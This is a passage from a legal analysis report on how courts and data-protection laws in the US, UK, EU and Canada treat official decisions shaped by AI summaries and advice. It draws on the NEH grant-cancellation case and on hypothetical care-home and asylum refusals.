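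The plaintiffs also had advantages that most people affected by algorithmic advice lack. They included national associations with thousands of members, and hundreds of other recipients had lost their grants in the same way. One scholar with a $60,000 grant could hardly have paid for a year of litigation to find out why she lost it. The plaintiffs were also lucky that Fox kept his question and ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet and that McDonald put his objection in an email.

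### If the chairman had adopted the list himself

Suppose McDonald had accepted DOGE's list without objecting, spent four hours going through 1,477 grants, at just under ten seconds each, and signed the letters himself. The free-speech and equal-protection holdings would probably stand, because he would have adopted the same unlawful criteria. The holding on authority would be much harder to defend, because the person Congress chose would have made the decision, even if he barely considered each grant.

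McMahon read the law as allowing the chair to act against particular recipients who had failed to meet the purposes of their grants, not to cancel grants en masse on ideological grounds. McDonald might therefore have exceeded his own powers. But McMahon's formal declaration on authority concerns DOGE's officials, and she stressed that a court may set aside a decision on this basis only in rare cases.

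A lawful criterion would make the case harder still. Imagine that Fox had asked ChatGPT which projects were seriously behind schedule, that one answer in five was wrong, and that McDonald had signed after the same ten-second look:

| Ground | What happened | Chairman adopts the same list | Chairman adopts a list of late projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably no violation |
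| Equal protection | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably no violation |
| DOGE's lack of authority | Unlawful | Hard to prove | Hard to prove |

A recipient whose project was on time would then have to argue that McDonald had decided badly, which is close to the claim that McMahon left undecided. The recipient would also have much less evidence. McDonald's email was some of the best proof that he had lost control, but he wrote it because he disagreed, and an official who trusts the list has no reason to write such an email.

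### The appeal

The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The American Council of Learned Societies and its fellow plaintiffs have a separate appeal before the same court, described in the council's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*. That appeal concerns NEH's closure of offices and programmes, not the cancelled grants.

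McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the recipients immediately, because a claim for money due under a grant may belong in a different court. By the end of June, NEH had begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

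A district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so the appeal will largely determine how much her reasoning influences other courts. The Second Circuit could uphold the judgment on free speech grounds alone, since the government has conceded that it cancelled grants because of their perceived connection to DEI. It would then not need to decide whether McDonald or DOGE was in charge.

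## Can a court set aside a decision because of the machine advice behind it?

If McDonald had signed the list of humanities grants himself, the recipients would have had to argue that he decided badly, and courts are reluctant to hear that argument. In *judicial review*, the usual procedure, a judge checks whether a public authority acted lawfully but does not normally decide whether its decision was good.

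*AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, lists the main grounds for challenging a decision in English law. An authority acts unlawfully if it follows an unfair procedure, exceeds its legal powers, ignores relevant considerations or relies on irrelevant ones, or does something outside the range of reasonable responses. If the authority loses, the judge usually sets the decision aside and the authority decides again, so a successful applicant may be refused a second time with better reasons.

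A refused asylum seeker can usually appeal to a tribunal, where a judge considers the claim afresh. A bad summary matters much less there, because the tribunal can read the interview transcript. But the tribunal does not need to rule on the summary and may never learn that one existed. English judges also tend to refuse judicial review to anyone who can appeal, so they may get few chances to rule on the asylum tools in individual cases.

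Judges developed most of the relevant law in cases about human advisers, long before officials had language models. The care-home case, in which a summary omitted the inspector's second letter, is a good test of that law.

### Did the authority find out enough?

The English duty to inquire comes from a dispute about grammar schools, which select their pupils by ability. In May 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, shelved its predecessor's plan to abolish five of them. It had until September to choose pupils for 240 places, and three teachers' unions threatened not to help. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the old plan. He could do this only if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably.

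The minister lost in the House of Lords in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976). Lord Diplock said a court should ask whether the minister had asked himself the right question and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether any sensible council would have gone ahead with selection despite the unions' threat. Diplock saw no sign that the minister had considered this, or had wondered whether head teachers would keep refusing once he had declined to stop the council. Diplock decided the case on that basis, so he did not need to rely on the test about gathering information, for which lawyers now mostly cite him.

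The minister's advisers had also served him badly. His department had defended the order with claims about staff appointments, building contracts and course planning, which Lord Wilberforce said the council had "completely exploded". He accepted that a court should not lightly override a minister backed by an expert department. But he held that if a minister's judgment depends on certain facts, the court must check that those facts exist and that the minister took them into account.

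Later judges made it hard for claimants to win on the second question. In the High Court case *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014), a group campaigning on behalf of distant relatives of King Richard III complained that the justice secretary had not consulted them or the public before licensing the exhumation of the king's remains from a Leicester car park. The judges said that an authority need only take reasonable steps to inform itself, and that it is mainly for the authority to decide how much to inquire. A court can intervene only if no reasonable authority could have believed it had the information it needed, not merely because the judge thinks further inquiries would have been sensible. The group lost, as the barrister Richard Harwood reported.

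The missing information must therefore be very important. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) cites another passage of the same judgment, which requires the information to be so central that deciding without it is irrational. He also cites *Balajigari*, a 2019 Court of Appeal ruling, for the principle that an authority with wide discretion has a greater need for the relevant facts.

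The care-home applicant would probably win on this ground, but not easily. The official refused the licence because of "unresolved" safety failings, so the central fact was whether the applicant had resolved them, and the official could have found out by reading a file already on her desk. The authority would reply that someone with thirty files has to rely on summaries, and that managers, not judges, decide how long officials spend on each. That reply might well succeed if the summary had omitted something merely helpful, such as a good reference from a resident's family, but it is much weaker when the missing page contradicts the only reason for the refusal.

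### What the decision-maker has to be told

In 1943 the Court of Appeal considered a wartime order requisitioning a factory owned by Carltona, a food company. A civil servant had signed the order, and the company objected that the people who legally held the power had never considered the matter. Lord Greene replied that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally. When an official decides on a minister's behalf, the law therefore treats the decision as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it in Parliament. Lawyers call this the *Carltona principle*.

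The principle is hard to apply to software. Sales warned against assuming that a power officials can exercise for a minister extends to an automated system. In *Around the Black Box*, Casale (2021) proposed using the principle to challenge decisions by machine-learning algorithms, on the grounds that no accountable and identifiable person makes them.

This would do little for the care-home applicant, because an authorised human did sign her refusal. She would have to show that the official had given up the decision altogether, which English courts do sometimes find. In 1970 a judge set aside a planning refusal because the housing minister had, in effect, let the agriculture minister decide. In another case, a home secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. Sales thinks courts may treat unthinking reliance on software the same way. He suggests that an official defending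 such a decision should be able to show meaningful oversight, the authority and competence to change the result, and consideration of all the relevant data. The care-home official had the authority but had not considered all the data. Still, she read the summary and reached her own conclusion from it, so the applicant would probably lose if she argued only that the official had given up the decision.

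The Carltona principle, which treats an official's decision as the minister's, also raises the question of whether an official's knowledge counts as the minister's. If it does, a department could defend almost any badly informed decision by pointing out that one of its officials knew the missing fact.

In 2005, the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a minister can be treated as knowing what officials never told him. The National Association of Health Stores had challenged a ban on products containing kava-kava, a herbal remedy associated with liver damage. Officials had not told the minister about the views of a leading expert on herbal medicine. The judges held that a minister, or a civil servant deciding for one, must know enough to consider everything the law requires him to consider, but does not have to know everything relevant. They upheld the ban because they did not think the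 expert's views were important enough to be something the minister had to consider.

This helps the care-home applicant considerably. If the law does not treat a minister as knowing what a civil servant knows, it cannot treat an official as knowing what is in a file merely because a computer has processed it. In the opinion for Open Rights Group, the lawyers took the same view of asylum claims. They thought it made no difference whether the software had processed a fact if the official had not considered it. The applicant would win if the law required the authority to consider whether she had fixed the safety breaches, as a licensing law would be expected to do.

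The closest precedent for a faulty summary is the Australian case *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A mining company had found uranium on land in the Northern Territory that a commissioner recommended granting to its traditional Aboriginal owners. His report understated what the company stood to lose, partly because the company had not been fully open about the deposit's location. The company later wrote to the government to correct the mistake, but the department's briefing for the minister who made the decision left out the correction, and he approved the grant.

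The High Court of Australia ruled for the company. The judges accepted that a minister cannot read everything and may rely on a departmental summary. But the law required this minister to consider the harm to the company. If the summary omitted a material and non-trivial fact about that harm, he had failed to consider it. He also had to use the most up-to-date information his department held.

Under this ruling the care-home applicant would have a very strong case. It would be enough that the authority had the letter, that the law required the official to consider its subject, and that the official did not know about it. She would not have to prove carelessness or explain how the software lost the letter, and she could concede that the tool was excellent and made only one such mistake in a thousand files. She had done nothing wrong, whereas the company in *Peko-Wallsend* won even though it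 had helped to cause the original error.

Policy decisions are harder to challenge in this way, because the law often leaves the minister to decide what is relevant. Take the rural clinic from earlier, which the ministry closed without knowing that the only bridge to the nearest hospital was about to shut. If the law let the minister close clinics whenever she thought this was in the public interest, her lawyers could argue that she had no legal duty to consider the bridge. The resident who mentioned the bridge would have a better argument about how the ministry handled the consultation. An English authority does not always have to consult, but if it does, it must give the responses conscientious consideration. Officials may summarise the responses, but if a filter discarded the resident's before anyone had read it, it would be difficult to call the ministry's consideration conscientious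 unless officials had checked what kinds of responses the filter was discarding.

### Mistakes of fact, and the chance to correct them

The applicant's best argument in England may be that the authority made a factual mistake. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the Court of Appeal accepted that such a mistake can make a decision unlawful if it causes unfairness. The judges described four conditions:

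- The decision-maker made a mistake about an existing fact, which can include a mistake about what evidence was available.
- The true fact is uncontentious and objectively verifiable.
- The claimant and her advisers were not responsible for the mistake.
- The mistake played a material part in the reasoning, though not necessarily a decisive one.

The care-home refusal meets all four conditions. The official thought the failings were unresolved, the inspector had confirmed in writing that they had been resolved, the applicant did not cause the mistake, and the refusal rested on the mistake. The applicant would not have to show that the authority had behaved irrationally, which is the hardest part of a challenge based on the duty to inquire.

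An asylum seeker would have more trouble with the second condition, because the Home Office often disputes the events she describes, such as a beating by soldiers. But the interview transcript would show whether she had mentioned the beating. If an official refused her claim for not mentioning it, when she had and the summary had left it out, the mistake would be as clear as the one in the care-home case. The lawyers for Open Rights Group saw a significant risk of errors like this, and thought it was greater because claimants never get to correct the summaries.

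The lawyers argued that fairness gives claimants a right to know that officials are using AI in their case and how, and to see the summary. No English court has yet decided whether claimants have this right. The lawyers had some support from *Balajigari*, in which the Home Office had refused migrants permission to settle because the earnings they had reported to it did not match their tax records, which it treated as dishonesty. The Court of Appeal held that the Home Office should first have told the migrants that it suspected dishonesty and let them reply.

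But the Home Office had made an accusation in that case, and a summary of a claimant's own words is not obviously an accusation. English courts have not generally required authorities to show people officials' internal notes on their files, and a judge might see the summary as one more internal note. The stronger part of the lawyers' argument is that the claimant is best placed to spot an omission. Given what is at stake in an asylum claim, a judge could well find that persuasive. It would be harder to persuade a judge that an applicant for a parking permit has the same right.

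### American courts and the official's mind

The American rules come from a long dispute about the Kansas City stockyards. In the 1930s the secretary of agriculture set maximum fees for firms that sold livestock there. The law required a "full hearing" first, and the firms complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on conversations with his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Hughes allowed other officials to take the evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, but whoever made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it.

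A language model could presumably do some of this sifting. If one in eleven summaries were rejected in an authority's own pilot, the authority might struggle to call the model competent, although human subordinates omit things too. The official would still have to appraise the evidence, and she can hardly appraise a letter she doesn't know about. If the licensing law required a full hearing, the care-home applicant ought to win.

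She might never be able to prove it. By the time the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the firms' lawyers had questioned the secretary at length about how he had studied the evidence and what he had discussed with his staff. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, because courts do not question judges about how they reached a verdict and should show officials the same respect. Later rulings allow such questioning if there is strong evidence of bad faith or the officials left no other explanation of the decision. The lawyers in the humanities grants case did question officials under oath, but most applicants have nothing like the evidence those plaintiffs eventually obtained.

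An American official must consider the evidence, but courts rarely let anyone question her about whether she did. One good reason for this rule is that officials would get little work done if every disappointed applicant could cross-examine them.

The applicant would do better to ignore the official's mind and argue from the file. When a federal agency's decision comes before a court, the judge compares the agency's reasons with the record it had. In a 1983 case about car safety, usually called *State Farm*, the Supreme Court said that a decision is arbitrary if the agency failed to consider an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The inspector's second letter would be part of the record, and the refusal contradicts it. The applicant could win without anyone mentioning software. (American states, not the federal government, usually license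 care homes, but many have similar rules.)

*State v. Loomis* was for years the most famous American case on algorithmic advice, but is now mainly of historical interest. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court upheld Eric Loomis's prison sentence, although the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose supplier kept its method secret. The court said judges could consider such scores if they also received written warnings about the program's limits, but could not treat the scores as decisive. The sentencing judge had said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. Loomis knew about the score and could check the answers about himself that went into it, whereas a person whose file has been through a summarising tool often doesn't know about the summary and can't check the information behind it.

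### Must the authority check the software too?

The rulings on omitted facts can help someone who finds out what a summary left out, but they do little to make an authority test its software before anyone is harmed. In 2025 and 2026, English lawyers began to disagree about whether the duty to inquire could make authorities run such tests.

Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, argues that the duty of inquiry should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. As Huq reports, Craig doubts that the ordinary threshold gives enough protection, since an authority loses only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries. He suggests that judges should look more closely when AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk.

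Huq agrees that authorities should have to do more, but thinks the ordinary threshold already allows for it. What an authority needs to know depends on what it is deciding and how. If officials rely heavily on an AI system, they may be unable to decide rationally without knowing whether it suits the task and how reliable it is. An authority that never looked for this information could therefore lose under the existing test.

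The two positions would lead to different results when an authority has done some testing, but not much. Suppose the licensing authority tried its tool on 300 files and checked the summaries for false statements but not for omissions. Under Craig's approach, a judge could decide for herself that this testing was inadequate. Under Huq's, she would have to find that no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with it. That would be difficult if forty other authorities had bought the same tool and tested it no better, because the standard of a reasonable authority depends partly on what authorities ordinarily do.

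Huq's argument would be easier for a court to adopt because it doesn't require a new test. It may also be enough in asylum cases, because English courts already examine decisions more closely when a person's life or freedom is at stake, which is much of what Craig wants. Their disagreement matters more in decisions about licences, benefits and school places.

Courts have some precedent for making an authority investigate its software. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never tried to make sure that the program was free of bias by race or sex. The supplier had refused on commercial grounds to reveal details of its training data, and the judges did not accept this as an excuse. They applied a duty in equality legislation rather than the common-law duty to inquire, but the reasoning would transfer easily. Sales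 suggested that a similar duty to inquire could include taking reasonable steps to examine the risk of bias in a system that an authority chooses to use.

The opinion for Open Rights Group makes this argument in the most detail. It says that the Home Office has a "heightened" duty to inquire into its two asylum tools, and that it should measure how often they are wrong, find out whether they make decisions worse, test them for bias, consider alternatives, and keep monitoring all this after the rollout. In its view, officials have not delegated their decisions to the software as long as it remains an aid. It also accepts that an official who properly considers all the source material makes no error by also using a summary.

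A judge might not accept the whole list. The Home Office was mainly responsible for deciding what to investigate, and it did run a pilot, though a weak one. Its position has since become harder to defend, because its experts failed 15% of the summaries they checked after the rollout and it has stopped testing the search tool. A court might accept that a reasonable department could have started using the tools on the evidence of the 2024 pilots, but not that it could ignore what it has learned since.

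Even if a court found the testing inadequate, a particular claimant might gain nothing. English judges must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. The Home Office could argue that the summary in her case was accurate, or that the official read the transcript anyway.

A challenge to the whole system would have a different problem, because the Home Office's policy could survive even if many officials don't follow it. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *A*, which Sales discussed, judges deciding whether a policy is itself unlawful should ask whether officials can follow it lawfully, or whether it will clearly lead them to act unlawfully in a material and identifiable number of cases. The Home Office's policy requires officials to read all the evidence, and an official who obeys it acts lawfully. The policy would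 be more helpful to a claimant who could prove that the official in her own case had not read all the evidence, because the department could not then argue that the summary was enough.

### Finding out in time

Most people who might have a good case will never know it. The Home Office, for instance, uses AI on asylum claims without telling the claimants. English authorities have no general duty to give reasons, though legislation or fairness often requires them to. The care-home applicant was lucky that the official mentioned "unresolved safety failings", which she knew at once was wrong. If the official had written only that the authority was "not satisfied as to suitability", she would have had no reason to suspect that a letter was missing.

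Judges also presume that officials have done their jobs properly unless evidence shows otherwise. A refusal letter may include a standard sentence saying that the official considered all the evidence. An applicant who wants to disprove this will usually need to see the summary.

An applicant can't count on getting the documents behind a decision, because English courts don't ordinarily order their disclosure in judicial review. Judges rely instead on the *duty of candour*, which requires an authority to volunteer the relevant facts, including those that harm its case. This works reasonably well when the authority knows what went wrong. But the care-home official could write a candid witness statement and still not mention the summary's omission, because she doesn't know about it. Someone would have to compare the summary with the file to find it, and the authority may see no reason to do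 so until the applicant identifies a specific mistake.

A claimant must also apply promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for the claim arose, unless the court grants an extension. In the humanities grants case, the plaintiffs' lawyers learned of ChatGPT's role nine months after the cancellation letters. An English claimant who waited that long to apply would be six months past the three-month limit.

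Sales proposed several changes that judges could make without new legislation. The duty of candour could apply before a claim begins, so that a claimant could learn how a system works before deciding whether to sue. Courts could extend the time limit more readily and allow more expert evidence and cross-examination. Where there are signs of a systemic problem, they could require the authority to explain the system and its results, because only the authority has the information. This last proposal would help most. If a claimant could show that the tool had omitted important letters from several other files, the authority would have to show that it had not omitted any from hers.

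These were suggestions in a lecture, and no court is bound to follow them. They would also make cases longer and more expensive. Janina Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

Judges may also hesitate to hold that officials could not lawfully rely on a particular tool, because thousands of earlier decisions might then be open to challenge. Sales noted that judges have said they will enforce the law even if chaos results, but he found it hard to identify a case in which they had expected chaos and gone ahead. He would prefer orders that do justice to the claimant and give the authority time to repair a system that generally works well. The care-home applicant might then get a new decision from an official who reads her whole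 file, while the authority keeps using the same tool for the other twenty-nine.

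## Why do many legal safeguards stop where a human signs?

The care-home applicant could use the arguments in the last section only if she found out that software had summarised her file. A statute could require the authority to tell her. Britain and the European Union both have such rules for automated decisions, but an official signed her refusal, so those rules probably don't apply.

The idea behind these rules goes back to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The EU turned this into a general right in 1995, and then into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. Legislators feared that machines would replace officials, so their main remedy was to bring an official back. That looks pointless if an official was there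 all along, though the applicant would still benefit from knowing about the software and being able to correct its output.

### The line in British law

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22C applies to a decision that uses personal data, has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and is made without meaningful human involvement. The authority must then give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq points out that the person has none of these rights if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

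The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on *profiling*, the use of software to evaluate something about a person, such as health or reliability. Ministers can also declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A government could therefore classify cases that use asylum summaries either way without passing a new Act.

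For the intelligence services, the Act uses a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an intelligence officer could have rejected the recommendation, even if the officer never looked at it.

Asylum files usually contain information about religion, ethnicity, health or political opinions, which the GDPR treats as sensitive. Under Article 22B, an authority cannot take a significant automated decision using such data unless the person explicitly consents or the authority meets strict conditions, such as legal authorisation and a substantial public interest. If a court found that asylum officials were not meaningfully involved in decisions, the Home Office might have been acting unlawfully, and sending claimants a notice might not be enough.

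### What counts as meaningful?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is Britain's data protection regulator. In draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it lists what the human should do or have:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
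- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- consider the relevant data and other factors behind the decision

The official should meet these criteria in every case, so checking one decision in twenty would not be enough. She must do so before the decision takes effect, and designing the software or typing in the data does not count. The organisation should record how she was involved.

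The care-home official clearly meets the second and third criteria, because she could have granted the licence. Whether she meets the last depends on what counts as "relevant data". She considered the three safety breaches on which she based the refusal, but not the inspector's letter confirming that the applicant had fixed them. The draft seems to be written for a system that reaches a result from data the reviewer can also see, and it does not settle what happens when the system selects what the reviewer sees.

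The authority is the first to judge whether its officials are meaningfully involved, and it has a reason to conclude that they are. If it is wrong, the applicant may never discover the mistake or be able to challenge it, because one of the rights she loses is the right to be told about the software.

Evidence from recruitment suggests that organisations do misclassify their tools. The ICO studied employers who described their automated tools as decision support and often found no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. In the impact assessment for its draft guidance, the ICO (2026) reported that organisations were applying the requirement inconsistently. This evidence comes from employers, but a ministry classifying its own tool has much the same incentive.

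Some duties apply whether or not a human signs the decision. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, notes that wider data protection law and public-sector rules often require human review and transparency. For instance, the care-home summary contains personal data about the applicant, so she could probably get a copy by asking the authority for her data, though something would have to prompt her to ask.

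### What the planned code may add

Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, but it is unlikely to take effect before 2027. The regulations define automated decision-making by reference to Article 22C, which leaves out assisted decisions. But the code must also cover the use of personal data in developing and using AI generally, so the ICO could include advice on summaries.

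The ICO could not use the code to give applicants new rights. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that such codes are non-binding guidance on existing obligations, as Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026) records. The ICO could help most by deciding whether an official who reads only a summary has taken the relevant data into account. It has said that its draft guidance will inform the code, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

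### When a score becomes the decision

The EU kept the original Article 22, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Its regulators said in 2017 that a decision still falls under the article if a human gives it only a token review. An authority may make such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or a law authorises it.

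In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the GDPR's limits on automated decisions (Article 22) to some cases where another organisation formally makes the decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that she would repay it. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA refused to give details, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how the score worked.

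The care-home case has the same gap between the official who signed and the supplier who built the tool. The ruling would help if a European council bought risk scores from a company and refused a licence to any childminder who scored above 15. The score would probably count as the decision, even if an official signed every refusal.

The SCHUFA ruling would be much harder to apply to a summary than to a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. An investigator can count how often officials follow a score, although a high rate might only mean that the score is good. Investigators cannot do this for a summary that recommends nothing, because officials have no recommendation to follow. British courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it, because the European Court of Justice made it after Britain left the EU.

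A second ruling, in February 2025, explained what people can ask for once a decision counts as automated. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might help, but sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. Rijo reports that a company claiming a trade secret must submit it to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose.

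The customer therefore had a clearer right to learn what the software did than an asylum seeker whose official relied on a summary. The asylum seeker would normally receive reasons for a refusal, but the official might not mention the summary, or know what it had left out.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected, and later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. In October 2026, Rijo still described the original article as the law.

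### The AI Act and preparatory work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does more for people affected by assisted decisions, because its strictest duties depend mainly on what a system is for. An annex lists high-risk uses, which include helping authorities to examine asylum claims and evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits. Four of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 14** requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of automation bias and override the output.
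- **Article 26** requires an authority to give this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people that it is using a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about them.
- **Article 27** requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using most of these systems.
- **Article 86** gives a person a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, if the decision is based on the system's output, has a legal or similarly significant effect, and seems to her to harm her health, safety or rights.

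The last of these is close to what an asylum seeker would need after an official relied on a faulty summary. The care-home applicant might not benefit, because the list does not include business licences.

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. A system can qualify for this exception by performing only a preparatory task for an assessment. The Act's explanatory recitals give indexing, searching, text processing and the translation of initial documents as examples. A supplier could plausibly argue that summarising also counts.

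Under the EU AI Act, the supplier makes the first judgment about whether its system is exempt from the high-risk rules. If it decides the system is exempt, it must document its reasoning and register the system. The judgment depends on the system's intended purpose. For example, if a tool summarizes transcripts and its instructions tell officials to use each summary as a guide before reading the full transcript, the supplier can call the tool preparatory, even if tired officials often stop at the summary. The Act requires suppliers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse only as part of risk management for systems already classified as high-risk.

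A regulator could reply that a summary materially influences a decision whenever it determines which facts the official knows. That would be a good argument, because the recitals justify the exception on the grounds that preparatory work has very little effect on the later assessment. The exception never covers a tool that profiles people, so one that also rated a claimant's credibility, for example, would almost certainly be high-risk. A tool that silently left out her arrest might not be, although the omission could harm her more than the rating would.

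### Which dates apply

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, but not the main duties for high-risk systems |
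| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed uses, including asylum and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

European standards bodies contributed to the delay by missing two deadlines for the technical standards that suppliers were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date.

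Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other three articles, so the right to an explanation may formally have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a claimant would struggle to use it before the rules for those systems apply. Public authorities may have even longer for older systems, because the Act as passed in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into compliance.

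### Rules that cover assistance

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2019, covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment in administrative decisions. A department must assess a system's likely impact on a four-level scale and publish the result. The department's duties to test the system, notify people and explain decisions generally become stricter at higher levels. At the top two levels a human must make the final decision, but the department must still meet its other duties. Under the British rules, by contrast, Article 22C usually does not apply when a human makes the final decision.

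The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies on the president's behalf, uses a different test. Its April 2025 memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI can meet this test whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test such systems beforehand, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who use them and offer a way to appeal where appropriate.

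The budget office issued the memorandum in the same week that Fox sent out the humanities grant cancellations. ChatGPT's answers look like a principal basis for many of the cancellations, but agencies had a year to comply with the memorandum, and their own chief AI officers can grant them waivers. A scholar who lost a grant probably could not sue over a breach, because the memorandum is an instruction to agencies.

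The "principal basis" test has a weakness when officials use summaries. An official who reads only a summary of an interview relies on that summary, but her agency could say that she based her decision on the interview. Canada's test avoids this argument because a summary can assist an official's judgment without being the basis for it.

### Five minutes with a summary

Suppose an official spends five minutes reading an AI summary of a 50-page asylum interview, never opens the transcript, and refuses the claim, though she has full power to grant it. The table compares how each set of rules would treat two versions of this case if the government concerned used such a tool. In the first, the summary only describes the interview. In the second, it recommends refusal and she follows the recommendation.

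| Rules | Summary only | Summary recommending refusal | Main protection if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not covered | Probably covered if officials nearly always follow it | A ban unless an exception applies, and an explanation |
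| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Depends on the preparatory-task exception | Almost certainly covered | Notice, trained oversight, a rights assessment and an explanation |
| Canada's directive | Probably covered | Covered | An impact assessment, with notice and explanation depending on its level |
| US memorandum | Probably covered | Covered | Testing, monitoring and a possible appeal |

The two GDPR rules probably fail in the first case because the official, not the software, chose the outcome, even though she knew very little about the claim. The British test would work better if it depended on whether she was meaningfully involved in assessing the *evidence*, because she would then have to examine some of it.

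A supplier could also exploit the difference between the two columns by deleting the recommendation. The official would read the same description of the interview and might well reach the same conclusion, but the claimant would probably lose her rights under both versions of the GDPR.

Legal safeguards cover policy decisions even less. The GDPR rules would not apply to the minister's decision to close the rural clinic after software had filtered out the response about the bridge, because that decision was not about a particular person. Consultation filters are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and Canada's directive concerns decisions about individual people and businesses. The American memorandum might cover a similar closure by a federal agency, because it refers to effects on safety, but only if the filter's output was a principal basis for the closure.

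### Would wider rules burden trivial uses?

Officials now use AI to search their email, translate letters and correct spelling. If every use required an impact assessment, a notice to the applicant and a right of appeal, an office could spend more time on paperwork than the software saved. Applicants would also see the notice on every letter and soon stop reading it, as most people have with cookie banners.

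This argument has already influenced the law. California's privacy regulator first drafted rules for businesses that covered technology that substantially helped a human decide. After objections about the cost, it limited them to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses must comply from January 2027. In Europe, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the latest amendments only postponed the problem. If she is right, covering every summarising tool as well would make it worse.

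But the rules could exclude most trivial uses without excluding all assistance. Article 22C already applies only to significant decisions, which the ICO says would not usually include a video service's recommendations. A second condition could limit the rules to software that selects, condenses or evaluates the evidence an official relies on. The rules would then cover a tool that summarised an asylum interview, but not a spell-checker used on the refusal. Translation software would be a borderline case, because dropping the word "not" can change what a claimant said.

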